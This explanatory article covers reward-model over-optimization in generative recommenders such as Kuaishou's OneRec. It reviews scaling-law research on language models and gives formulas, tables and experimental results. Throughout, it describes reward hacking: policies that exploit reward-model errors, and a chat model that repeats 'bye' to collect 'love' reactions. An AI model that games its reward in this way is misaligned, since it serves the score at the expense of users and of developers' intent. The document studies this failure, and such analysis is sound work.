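# Over-optimization of reward models in recommender systems, and anchoring to a supervised policy as a remedy

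## What does it mean to train a recommender against a learned reward?

A recommender system picks the few items a user sees next from a catalogue too large to browse. Streaming services, online shops and short-video apps all run one. Over the past decade, the large ones were mostly cascades. A retrieval stage cut the catalogue down to hundreds or thousands of candidates, and a series of ranking models, each needing more computation than the last, cut those down to a handful. Since 2025, several companies have replaced part or all of the cascade with a single generative model, which they train much as AI companies train chat models. The model first learns to imitate logged behaviour. It is then trained with reinforcement learning (RL), which makes outputs more likely when they earn a high score and less likely when they earn a low one. The score often comes from a second model trained on past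 user feedback.

That score is the *proxy reward*, which training optimizes as a stand-in for the *true reward*, the outcome the score should represent. *Over-optimization* occurs when training keeps raising the proxy reward after the true reward has begun to fall. Developers usually guard against this with an *anchor*, which is any part of training that keeps the new model close to the one produced by the imitation stage, or to the logged behaviour itself.

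The fullest public account of such a system comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform with 400 million daily users. *OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a single model that could replace the cascade, and the *OneRec Technical Report* (OneRec Team, 2025) covers the version that later handled about a quarter of requests. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents supervised training followed by RL as standard practice for generative recommenders, and lists systems from Kuaishou, Taobao, Tmall, JD and Pinterest.

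### The feed as a policy

When someone opens the app, a server typically sends 5 to 10 videos. Each video in the catalogue has some probability of being sent to that person at that moment, such as 0.002 for a cooking lesson and 0.0001 for a football clip. A rule that sets these probabilities for every user is called a *policy*, a term that doesn't imply intent here.

The *behaviour policy* is the system whose recommendations produced the logged data. At Kuaishou, this was at first the old cascade. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on the successor system, explains that the cascade is too complex for the team to recover the probabilities of its recommendations. For records from the cascade, the team substitutes the new model's own current probability. For anchoring, this means that no one can directly measure how far a new policy has moved from the system that generated its data, only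 how far it has moved from another model that imitates that system.

### Supervised training on logged items

Kuaishou has billions of videos, too many for a model to have one output for each. OneRec therefore represents each video by a *semantic ID*, a short sequence of tokens. An encoder turns the video's caption, speech, on-screen text, cover and some of its frames into vectors. A clustering algorithm sorts the vectors of all videos into 8,192 groups, and a video's group number becomes its first token. The algorithm then subtracts each group's centre from the vectors in that group, clusters the remainders into another 8,192 groups to get the second token, and repeats the step for the third.

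The *OpenOneRec Technical Report* (2025), which describes an openly released relative of the system, notes that videos with similar content share their first tokens, so what the model learns about one carries over to the others. Three tokens allow about 550 billion combinations, far more than there are videos, so most combinations don't correspond to any video.

Once items are tokens, recommendation becomes next-token prediction, the task language models are trained on. The model takes a summary of the user (profile, the last 20 videos, a longer record of strong engagement, a compressed viewing history) and assigns probabilities to the first token of the next video, then to the second given the first, then to the third given the first two. The probability of the video is the product of the three, so token probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 give 0.015. Training adjusts the model to raise that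 product for the video in the log. Kuaishou's pipeline processes about 18 billion log records a day, and a model with just under a billion parameters needed roughly 100 billion of them to converge. This stage produces the *supervised policy*.

Kuaishou's developers go further because, according to the *OneRec Technical Report*, a model at this point only fits the distribution of videos that the older system showed users, and so cannot exceed that system's limits.

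A model that imitates the best of an old system's output can beat that system's average. Deng and colleagues selected their training sessions by signs of quality, such as five or more videos actually watched, a long total viewing time, or a like or share. In an online test on 1% of Kuaishou's main traffic, their one-billion-parameter model raised total watch time by 1.21% over the existing cascade before any preference training. Training against a reward model then increased the gain to 1.68%. However, imitation cannot teach a model that a user would have liked a video that never appeared in their feed.

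### Reinforcement learning against the P-Score

RL requires feedback on videos that the user was never shown. A feed answers each request only once, so the log records the user's reaction to the videos that appeared but not to the alternatives. Developers therefore train a *reward model* on past feedback to predict how a given user would respond to a given video, and then apply it to anything the policy generates.

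OneRec's reward model outputs the *P-Score*, short for preference score. Traditional ranking systems predicted clicks, likes, comments and watch time separately, then added up the predictions using hand-tuned weights that were the same for every user. The P-Score replaces this sum with a neural network. A separate sub-network, or tower, learns to predict each kind of engagement. The internal states of all the towers, together with representations of the user and the video, pass into a final network that outputs a single number, which is trained on the labels for all the objectives at once. The mix can therefore differ between a user who comments often but rarely finishes a video and one who watches to the end without commenting. However, the P-Score is still based only on what users do in the app, not on their later judgments of whether the time was well spent.

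During training, the policy generates 512 candidate videos for each user in a random 1% sample, and the reward model scores every candidate. The algorithm turns these scores into *advantages* by subtracting the mean score of the user's candidates and dividing by the standard deviation. If three candidates score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the advantages are roughly −0.9, −0.5 and +1.4. An update then raises the probability of candidates with positive advantages and lowers that of the rest, with limits on the step size. Every 1,000 steps, the updated model replaces the one generating candidates.

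Training doesn't require users to watch any of the 512 videos, so no user feedback corrects the reward model's scores. Because advantages are relative to the group, some video nearly always gets a positive advantage, even when the whole group is mediocre.

*Towards Sample-Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Recommendation* (2026) calls it infeasible to apply RL directly to a general-purpose language model for recommendation, because random exploration of such a large catalogue almost never finds anything that earns a reward. Starting RL from a supervised policy makes most guesses at least plausible.

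This kind of training comes from work on chat models. *ReAlign* (2026), a paper on reordering recommendation lists, traces it to reinforcement learning from human feedback and to direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. Deng and colleagues used direct preference optimization in their first OneRec. They generated 128 candidate sessions per user and trained on the pair with the highest and lowest reward model scores.

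The source of the reward varies across systems. Some reuse a ranking model as the reward model. *OneMall* (2026) describes this arrangement for Kuaishou's e-commerce recommender, and the experiments in *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (2026) use a ranking network that stays frozen throughout RL. Other systems have no learned reward. In the configuration that Chen and colleagues treat as the most common, a candidate earns a positive reward only if it matches the next item in the log. The version of OneRec-V2 that Kuaishou tested at scale based its reward on users' actual watch time, relative to their own habits with videos of similar length.

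### Measuring how far a policy has moved

To claim that a policy has stayed close to where it started, one needs a fixed point and a ruler. The fixed point is the *reference policy*, usually the supervised policy as it stood when RL began. (Kuaishou's papers use "reference model" for something else, the model that generates the candidates.) The usual ruler is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. For one user, a trained policy π and a reference policy π₀, it is

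KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(i) · ln( π(i) / π₀(i) ),

where the sum runs over all items i. In a catalogue of three videos the arithmetic looks like this:

| Video | Reference π₀ | Trained π | π · ln(π / π₀) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking lesson | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.153 |
| Football highlights | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.081 |
| Prank clip | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.458 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.224 |

The trained policy is about 0.22 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) from the reference. Identical policies give 0, the minimum. The direction matters, since swapping the two policies in the formula gives 0.19. Chen and colleagues' training objective uses the direction in the table. For a whole feed, one averages this value over users.

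Suppose the reference policy had given the prank clip a probability of 0.02 and the other two 0.6 and 0.38. The same trained policy's KL divergence from it would be 1.27 nats. KL divergence increases much more when training promotes something the reference policy almost never recommends than when training reshuffles items the reference policy already recommends often.

The reason to stay close to the supervised policy is that the reward model learned from reactions to what earlier systems showed. Its predictions near that policy are based on many records of similar recommendations, but far from it they are extrapolations. Language models trained with RL often learn to produce nonsense that scores well if there is no penalty on KL divergence from the original model, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Recommender developers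 can choose among several kinds of anchor, and OneRec's developers replaced the KL penalty with supervised training that continues alongside RL.

### Two gaps between the score and the user

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure that tracks an outcome well tends to stop tracking it once people optimize the measure.

In a feed, the average P-Score, watch time and likes might all rise over the first weeks of RL. Later, the P-Score might keep climbing while watch time levels off and then drops, because the policy has learned to fill the feed with a type of clip that the reward model overrates. Someone tracking only the P-Score would miss the drop.

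*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a similar problem in a chat model trained to attract "love" reactions, which users had often given to affectionate sign-offs. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most aggressively trained version, which began to repeat the word within its replies. A more moderately trained version reached 2.0% without the repetition.

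Two different failures can lie behind such a pattern, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

The *prediction gap* is the difference between the engagement the reward model predicts and the engagement that occurs. Selecting candidates by their predicted reward widens this gap. If 512 candidates are all equally good for a user, and the reward model's errors are random and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, the top score will on average exceed the true value by about three standard deviations, or 0.15. RL pushes hardest toward that candidate. Random errors largely cancel across many users, but systematic errors recur. If the reward model overrates clips that open with a question, for example, the policy learns to supply such clips to user after user. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* calls this reward hacking, which it defines as exploiting patterns or biases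 in the reward model without any actual improvement.

Online A/B tests, which give some users the new policy and others the old one, can expose the prediction gap because they measure what people actually do. Offline comparisons may miss it entirely. Deng and colleagues compared models offline using a pre-trained reward model, the same kind that had picked their training pairs. A policy that exploited the reward model's errors would therefore look like an improvement.

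The *welfare gap* is the difference between what engages users and what is good for them. Even a reward model that predicted engagement perfectly would not close it, since someone can watch for an hour, exactly as predicted, and later wish they hadn't. OneRec-V2 replaced the reward model with real watch time, which removes the reward model's errors but not this gap. A/B tests do not reveal the gap either when the outcomes they measure are forms of engagement, and Kuaishou's main ones are time spent in the app and retention over seven days.

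Chat developers have faced a similar problem. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), on chat models in production, reports that predictions of users' thumbs-up correlated well with the team's main measure of preference, but the team judged them unsuitable for direct optimization. One reason was that users tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to an early clarifying question, so an accurate predictor would favour long answers over useful questions.

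Staying near the supervised policy clearly matters for the prediction gap, because the reward model has the most data there, but its effect on the welfare gap is much less clear. The supervised policy learned from the logs of a system already optimized for engagement, and OneRec's continuing supervised stage discards the half of viewing sessions with the shortest play time. Anchoring to such a policy ties the feed to an older compromise between the platform's interests and the user's, while RL keeps pulling away from it throughout training. Does the anchor limit the damage from these two gaps, or only delay it?

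## What happens when a language model is optimized too far against a reward model?

Finding the point where optimization becomes harmful takes many measurements of the true reward, and collecting human judgments for each one is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by replacing the human raters with a model. The models they used at OpenAI are now several generations old, but much of the later work on over-optimization either refits their curves or tries to explain them.

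### A model in place of the raters

The "gold" model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had earlier trained on human preferences, and its score was defined as the true reward. The team generated 100,000 pairs of responses to written instructions and marked the response with the higher gold score as the winner of each pair. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs and held back the other 10,000 for validation.

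They then optimized a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and recorded the gold score during optimization. The initial policy was a GPT-3 model that had been trained with supervision on human-written answers, so it corresponds to a recommender's supervised policy. One method was RL without a KL penalty, which they omitted because a side test had shown that it widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, and the system outputs the one with the highest proxy score, so a larger n means stronger optimization.

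The paper lists the answers that a proxy model with 12 million parameters scored highest for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a confused answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, with 0.95 and 0.55, so its gold score was higher than the sponge's. Gold scores for a single question can vary erratically like this, but averaged over many questions, the gold score rises smoothly and then falls as the number of answers grows, while the proxy score keeps climbing.

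### Two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved by d = √KL(π ‖ π₀), where π₀ is the policy before optimization. They took the square root because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. With the gold score of π₀ set to zero, these two formulas fitted the gold score R:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

RL: R(d) = d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b are positive and differ between the two methods. Roughly, a determines how fast the policy improves at first, and b determines how soon it stops improving.

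The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, a − 2bd, is zero. This happens at d = a/2b, where the gold score is a²/4b. The score falls back to zero at d = a/b, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence. With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when the KL divergence is 6.25 nats and falls back to zero at 25 nats.

The RL curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak, so its decline is more drawn out. The RL formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right very near the start. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this but kept the formula because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

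For best-of-n, the KL divergence needs no measurement. Rank all possible responses by proxy score, and let u be the share of the policy's output that a given response beats. For a single random response, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 responses must all fall below it. The KL divergence is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density, which equals ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. That last average is −1/n, so

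KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 1,000 this is 6.91 − 1.00, or 5.9 nats, and for n = 60,000 it is 11.00 − 1.00, or 10.0 nats. Taking 60 times as many samples raises d only from 2.4 to 3.2. Under the made-up constants above, the gain would peak at about 1,400 samples and fall to zero at about 200 billion.

In the paper's best test, Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The formula predicted the new gold scores well.

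The derivation assumes that no two responses tie. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) states the formula as an upper bound, which holds in general. The gap between the bound and the true value hardly matters for long texts, but it does for a short list of options. In the three-video catalogue of the previous section, a policy that always shows the prank clip is ln(1/0.2) = 1.6 nats from the reference. No value of n can move the policy further than that, although the formula gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

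KL divergence isn't comparable across optimization methods. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, RL moved the policy much further in KL than best-of-n did for the same improvement or the same damage. Policy changes unrelated to reward increase KL without affecting the proxy or gold score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal with little KL divergence. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, and RL reached a higher peak. A recommender team therefore can't assume that a KL budget that is safe for a chat model is safe for its own system.

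Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so their gold scores started to fall later. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and so gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The comparison covers only these two policy sizes.

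### Why noise alone cannot make the curve fall

The simplest explanation for the gap between proxy and gold scores is noise. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, who sorted the effects behind Goodhart's law into four kinds, call this one *regressional Goodhart*. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward X plus an independent error Z. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for high X and partly for lucky Z. If both are normally distributed, the expected true reward of an output with proxy score x is

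E[X | x] = E[X] + (x − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

Suppose the true reward and the error both average zero, with variances of 1 and 0.25. The ratio of the true reward's variance to the proxy's is then 1/1.25, or 0.8, so outputs with proxy scores of 2 and 4 have expected true rewards of 1.6 and 3.2. If the error's variance is also 1, the ratio drops to 0.5 and the expected true rewards drop to 1 and 2.

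Noise thus accounts for part of every gain in proxy score, but the ratio is always above zero, so expected true reward still rises with the proxy score. The curve can flatten but can't turn down. Since the measured curves do turn down, at least one of the assumptions must be false. The errors might have heavy tails, meaning that huge errors are far more common than under a normal distribution, or they might depend on the kind of output.

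Gao and colleagues expect extrapolation, which they call *extremal Goodhart* after Manheim and Garrabrant, to be the main cause. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the reward model's training data, the reward model learns that length is good, and the policy then produces answers longer than any in the data, for which the rule no longer holds. On this reading, noise explains why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score from the start, and extrapolation explains b. The paper offers this as an interpretation and has no experiment that separates the two. If it is correct, staying close to the reference policy should help with extrapolation, which gets worse with distance from that policy. It would not reduce the share lost to noise, which occurs at any distance.

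### The same curve without a reward model

By 2024, many developers had replaced the separate reward model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of outputs and has no separate score to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which differ from it in the shape of the loss function. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. Instead of using a gold model, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset.

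All three methods have a coefficient, β, that sets how strongly training holds the policy to its reference, and the team tried seven values. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With the loosest settings, they peaked after about a quarter of one pass through the data, then declined. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model under IPO showed little or no decline. Correcting for length, a known weakness of DPO, changed the curve but didn't remove the decline.

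Gao and colleagues' RL formula fitted the win rates with about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, did about as well as the RL formula. The data therefore confirm the rise and fall but don't show which of the two formulas fits better.

This happens because DPO still has a reward model, implicit in the policy. Its reward for an output is β · ln(π/π₀), which is positive for any output whose probability has grown. The training pairs cover a tiny part of all possible outputs, and the loss barely constrains the rest. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with one prompt and three possible responses. The dataset holds two contradictory pairs, one preferring the first response to the second and the other the reverse. A policy that gives each of those two responses half the probability minimizes the loss, but so does one that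 gives nearly all the probability to the third response, which appears in neither pair. In a toy decision problem, all three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences absent from the data, while the sequences in the training pair became less likely.

The first OneRec was trained with DPO on pairs picked by a reward model, so it could suffer both from errors in the reward model and from a loss that only weakly constrains its behavior on videos outside the pairs.

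### What has held up since

Neither the 2022 nor the 2024 experiment used human raters to measure the outcome, and both used models that are small and old by current standards. Later work has confirmed the general pattern but found it to be less universal.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, distinguish four ways the true reward can change as n grows in best-of-n sampling. It can improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Their abstract calls the rise and fall inevitable, although their own list includes three other outcomes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample, a proxy reward that is too high by the same constant for every output. This proxy still picks exactly the outputs that the true reward would pick. The harm comes from errors concentrated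 on the outputs that optimization favours.

Human ratings now support the early part of the curve. In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) used datasets in which several people had rated the same items, such as summaries and translations. In most of their tests, one person's ratings served as the proxy and the others' as the true reward. They proved that when optimization shifts probability gently toward high-scoring items, the gain is approximately A·√KL + B·KL. The constant A is √2 times the covariance of proxy and true reward, divided by the standard deviation of the proxy. This is the best-of-n formula with d = √KL, except that B can have either sign. With its constants estimated from 30% of the items, the formula predicted the gains on the rest better than a version with A alone.

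However, Choi and colleagues checked it only up to a KL divergence of 0.10 nats. Even choosing the better of two samples gives a KL divergence of ln 2 − ½, or 0.19 nats. The human ratings therefore cover only the early part of the rise, long before any fall that Gao and colleagues saw. In a small test with actual DPO training, scored by a frozen reward model instead of people, the gain was about half of what the idealized shift would give at the same KL divergence.

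*RePO* (2025), on a later preference-training method, reports that the RL formula also fits win rates when d stands for the average gap in implicit reward between better and worse outputs. A curve with two free constants that still fits after its horizontal axis has changed meaning is a useful summary, but the fit gives little evidence about the mechanism.

Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback helps, though less each time. Gao and colleagues used their RL formula to estimate the effect of splitting the same total distance d into k stages and training a new reward model for each. Assuming that a and b stay the same and that the distances add up, the final gold score is b · d · ln k higher than with a single stage. Ten stages add 2.3·b·d, and a hundred add twice that. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, cites later work in which repeated retraining slowed over-optimization,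 but with a smaller benefit each round.

The newest experiment casts doubt on how developers choose reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied generative reward models, which are language models that read two responses and write down which is better. They trained policies of up to 8 billion parameters to write stories using online DPO, which draws fresh pairs from the current policy throughout training. The gold model was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes for stories. The proxy judges had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and some wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict while others gave it straight away.

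On a fixed set of human-written stories, reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than judges that gave immediate verdicts, at every size. But when used for training, the immediate-verdict judges produced policies with higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched settings. Even within a single training run, a version of a reasoning judge that was 79.2% accurate trained a better policy than a later version that was 82.3% accurate. A recommender team that picks its reward model by accuracy on logged reactions relies on the same kind of test, which failed here to identify the better judge for training.

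Gold ratings again peaked and then fell. By the end of training, they had dropped by an average of 60 points with the immediate-verdict judges and 130 with the reasoning judges, on an Elo scale like the one used in chess. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the experiment can't show that reasoning caused the larger drop.

The gold model was an unreliable standard. In one setting, 94% of the stories written at the gold rating's peak opened with the same line. When Raychev and colleagues had a different, much larger judge compare the peak stories, it chose those from the immediate-verdict side in only 42 of 80 cases, close to chance.

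Their sweep of β complicates the case for a tight anchor. The loosest setting they tried reached the highest peak gold rating, 1,122, compared with 357 for the tightest. However, the policy had moved less than one nat from its reference, according to the smoothed KL values that survive from those runs. In this range, holding the policy closer to its reference mostly limited improvement.

### How much more data buys

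The obvious remedy for an inaccurate reward model is more feedback. Gao and colleagues found that more data gave better gold scores, but no clean rule for how much better. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. If the reward model learns from M comparisons and the policy has a KL budget of K nats, the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as

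√min(ln M, K).

Either the KL budget or the amount of data sets the limit, whichever is smaller. Increasing the KL budget does not help once the data have run out, and adding data does not help if the policy is not allowed to move far enough to use them.

The theory behind the rule treats optimization as picking a winner. There is a large stock of possible responses, and each has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A given prompt makes a fraction p of them relevant. The policy knows nothing about the rewards except the outcomes of M comparisons. Aouad and colleagues prove that no policy can gain more than

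σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

One of the proof's two bounds on the gain comes from the KL budget K. A standard inequality limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t, and this limit is lowest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This gives a theoretical basis for the square root that Gao and colleagues found by fitting.

M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons provide no information about the other responses, so choosing one of those yields an average reward. The best result is therefore the highest of 2pM normal draws. Its expected value is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), and it grows very slowly with the number of draws.

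They also give a method that comes close to the limit. It compares every pair among about √(2M) responses, which uses up the M comparisons and yields a complete ranking. For each prompt, it then draws about e^K of the relevant responses at random and outputs the highest-ranked one, which keeps the KL divergence within K nats. When both the KL budget and the data are large, the gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper limit. The gain grows at the same rate when raters make random mistakes, as long as the better response is still more likely to win.

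The experiment used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site. The team paired these responses into 300,000 comparisons and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of them. They then ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy reached.

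For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) fit these peaks with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for a line in √M and 0.571 for a line in M. Across all ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and optimization method, the R² for √(ln M) ranged from 0.947 to 0.992.

A line in ln M, without the root, fit nearly as well, with 0.990 for the smallest proxy. It fit very slightly better when that proxy was trained on noisy labels, with about a third of the outcomes reversed. The square root fit better for the larger proxies, by small but statistically significant margins. The experiment therefore strongly supports logarithmic growth but provides weaker evidence for the exact square root. It also tested the role of data only at the peak. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and policy training, as opposed to selection among samples, to future work.

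Logarithms make data a weak lever. The table takes the rule at face value, with a KL budget large enough not to interfere.

| Comparisons M | ln M, the KL budget the data can support (nats) | √(ln M) | Attainable gain, relative to one million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 2.63 | −29% |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 3.72 | 0 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 20.7 | 4.55 | +22% |

Increasing the number of comparisons from a million to a billion raises the attainable gain by about 22%, but only if the KL budget also rises by half, from 13.8 to about 20.7 nats. If the budget stays at 13.8 nats, the extra comparisons add no gain.

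The percentage depends on how widely useful each comparison is. If only one response in a thousand is relevant to a given prompt, the upper limit rises by 38% over the same range, since there is more left to learn. A billion is also more than 3,000 times the size of the largest dataset in the experiment.

The formula levels off and never falls, unlike the measured curves. The proxy in the proof is the best estimate of the true reward that the comparisons allow, and optimizing harder against such an estimate can't lower the expected true reward. A trained reward model is a less accurate estimate from the same data, and optimization can exploit its errors. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on the true reward achievable with the feedback, and how far a real system falls below that limit depends on its reward model.

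Even the ceiling depends on the comparisons measuring the right thing. Every label in these experiments came from the gold model, either exactly or with random mistakes, so more labels always brought the proxy closer to it. The experiments therefore cover the *prediction gap* of the previous section but not the *welfare gap*. Gao and colleagues name the mismatch between labels and what people intend as the main limitation of their work.

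Suppose the outcome recorded in the labels and the outcome people care about are both normally distributed, with the same standard deviation and a correlation of 0.6. A policy that raises the recorded outcome by one standard deviation then raises the other by 0.6 standard deviations. Using a billion labels instead of a million would increase both gains by 22% and leave their ratio at 0.6. Where the two outcomes diverge, a proxy that predicts the recorded outcome more accurately would only move the policy into that region more efficiently.

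Kuaishou's logs record what people watched, liked or skipped, so training on more of them makes a model better at predicting those actions. Similarly, a proxy trained on unlimited labels from Gao and colleagues' gold model would learn to rank the pothole above the sponge.

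## Do recommenders over-optimize their reward models too?

Language-model researchers can use a gold model to plot the true reward throughout optimization. Recommender developers have no equivalent, so they have compared the learned reward with what users did in A/B tests or with items held out from old logs. In several of these comparisons, the learned reward rose without a matching gain in the outcome it was meant to represent. The clear declines in outcomes come from offline tests on shopping data. In live tests at Kuaishou, the main outcomes mostly levelled off, while some secondary ones fell.

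### Rewarding predicted views

OneRec's usual reward, the P-Score, blends many kinds of engagement. To measure the effect of RL on a single objective, OneRec's developers also trained versions on the predicted *view-through rate*, a ranking model's estimate of the probability that a user will view a video. The *OneRec Technical Report* treats watch time and app stay time, the total time users spend in the app, as the online counterparts of this reward, and reports both as percentage changes from Kuaishou's old cascade.

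One experiment compared training on candidates generated by the pre-trained model with training on candidates generated by the current policy, which change as the policy changes. Using the current policy raised the predicted view-through rate from 0.2262 to 0.2389, an increase of 5.6%. The gain in watch time rose from 5.35% to 6.19%, but the gain in app stay time barely moved, from 1.51% to 1.56%. That difference is below the 0.1% that Kuaishou treats as statistically significant for stay time. The developers blamed a poorly defined reward, "leading to slight reward hacking".

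The "reference models" in the published table are these two generators, not reference policies. Training included no KL penalty, so the experiment doesn't show how distance from the supervised policy affects online outcomes.

It doesn't prove reward hacking either. Even with a perfectly accurate reward model, stay time could level off because people have limited free time. A direct test would compare the predicted view-through rate with the actual rate for the videos that users saw, but the published tables contain only the predicted rate.

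In the same set-up, the size of a gain in the reward was a poor guide to the gain in stay time. When the developers generated candidates with beam search, which extends only the most probable token sequences, instead of random sampling, the predicted rate rose by just 1.5%, but stay time went from +1.16% to +1.76%. Increasing the number of candidates per user from 128 to 512 raised the predicted rate by 2.0% and stay time from +1.49% to +1.82%. A further increase to 2,048 changed neither by much. In another experiment, a 5.6% gain in the reward came with a gain of 0.05 points in stay time.

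The developers also varied how many videos the model generates for each request when it serves users.

| Videos generated | Training | Predicted view-through rate | Watch time | App stay time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Without RL | 0.1978 | +1.62% | −0.10% | −4.18% |
| 32 | With RL | 0.2138 | +3.17% | +0.39% | −9.87% |
| 128 | Without RL | 0.2239 | +4.61% | +1.11% | −12.75% |
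| 128 | With RL | 0.2387 | +5.22% | +1.49% | −15.06% |
| 512 | Without RL | 0.2444 | +6.32% | +1.66% | −15.54% |
| 512 | With RL | 0.2494 | +5.88% | +1.75% | −13.88% |

Some of the relative improvements from RL in the published table don't match the values in its rows. For 128 videos, the table lists a 1.53% gain in watch time, but the values give 0.58%. For 32 videos, it lists a 3.69% drop in videos viewed, but the values give 5.9%.

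With 32 or 128 videos, RL raised the predicted rate and both measures of time. With 512, the number Kuaishou chose for production, RL raised the predicted rate by 2.0% but lowered the gain in watch time from 6.32% to 5.88%. Stay time rose by 0.09 points, just under Kuaishou's threshold. So the reward and one of its two targets moved in opposite directions. This is the closest these experiments come to the falling part of Gao and colleagues' curves, and the evidence is a single comparison.

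The last column shows a larger drawback. Users viewed fewer videos under every version than under the old cascade. With 512 generated videos and no RL, they viewed 15.5% fewer videos but spent 6.3% more time watching, or about 26% more time per video. RL can't explain this drop, because that model didn't use it. The predicted rate also rises with the number of videos generated, as it would in best-of-n sampling, so a scoring step probably picks the feed from them. Anchoring the policy during training would not constrain that step.

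The developers treated videos viewed as a secondary measure but cautioned that longer watching doesn't necessarily mean better recommendations. RL did better with the P-Score as its reward, raising watch time by 0.21%, stay time by 0.26% and videos viewed by 0.17% on the main app. All three also rose on Kuaishou Lite, a second version of the app.

In a separate test, the developers let the reward model select among the videos that the RL-trained policy had generated. All eight online measures improved on both apps. On the main app, likes went from 2.00% below the old cascade to 2.43% above it. Optimizing harder against the P-Score therefore still improved engagement in this test, as we would expect if performance had not yet peaked.

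### Offline tests in which accuracy fell

In offline tests, researchers instead hide an item from the end of each user's history and check whether the model recommends it. The hit rate is the share of users whose hidden item appears in the top ten. NDCG@10 also takes the item's position into account. A hidden item at rank r in the top ten scores 1/log₂(r + 1), so first place scores 1 and third place scores 0.5. Anything below tenth place scores 0.

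In *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with half a billion parameters to generate the title of the next product in a user's history. They used Amazon data on industrial and scientific products and compared four rewards.

| Reward | What earns a high score | Hit rate | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The next product in the log, and nothing else | 0.1705 | 0.1220 |
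| Exact match plus ranking | As above, with larger penalties for wrong products that the model ranks high | 0.1707 | 0.1256 |
| Semantic | A product similar in meaning to the next one in the log | 0.0587 | 0.0394 |
| Collaborative | A product that SASRec, a conventional recommender, scores highly for this user | 0.0889 | 0.0414 |

During training, the semantic and collaborative rewards kept rising while NDCG@10 fell. The collaborative result is more surprising because the language model trained on SASRec's scores recommended less accurately than SASRec itself, which had a hit rate of 0.1088 and an NDCG@10 of 0.0806. Similarly, Raychev and colleagues found that the more accurate judge of stories was often the worse one to train against.

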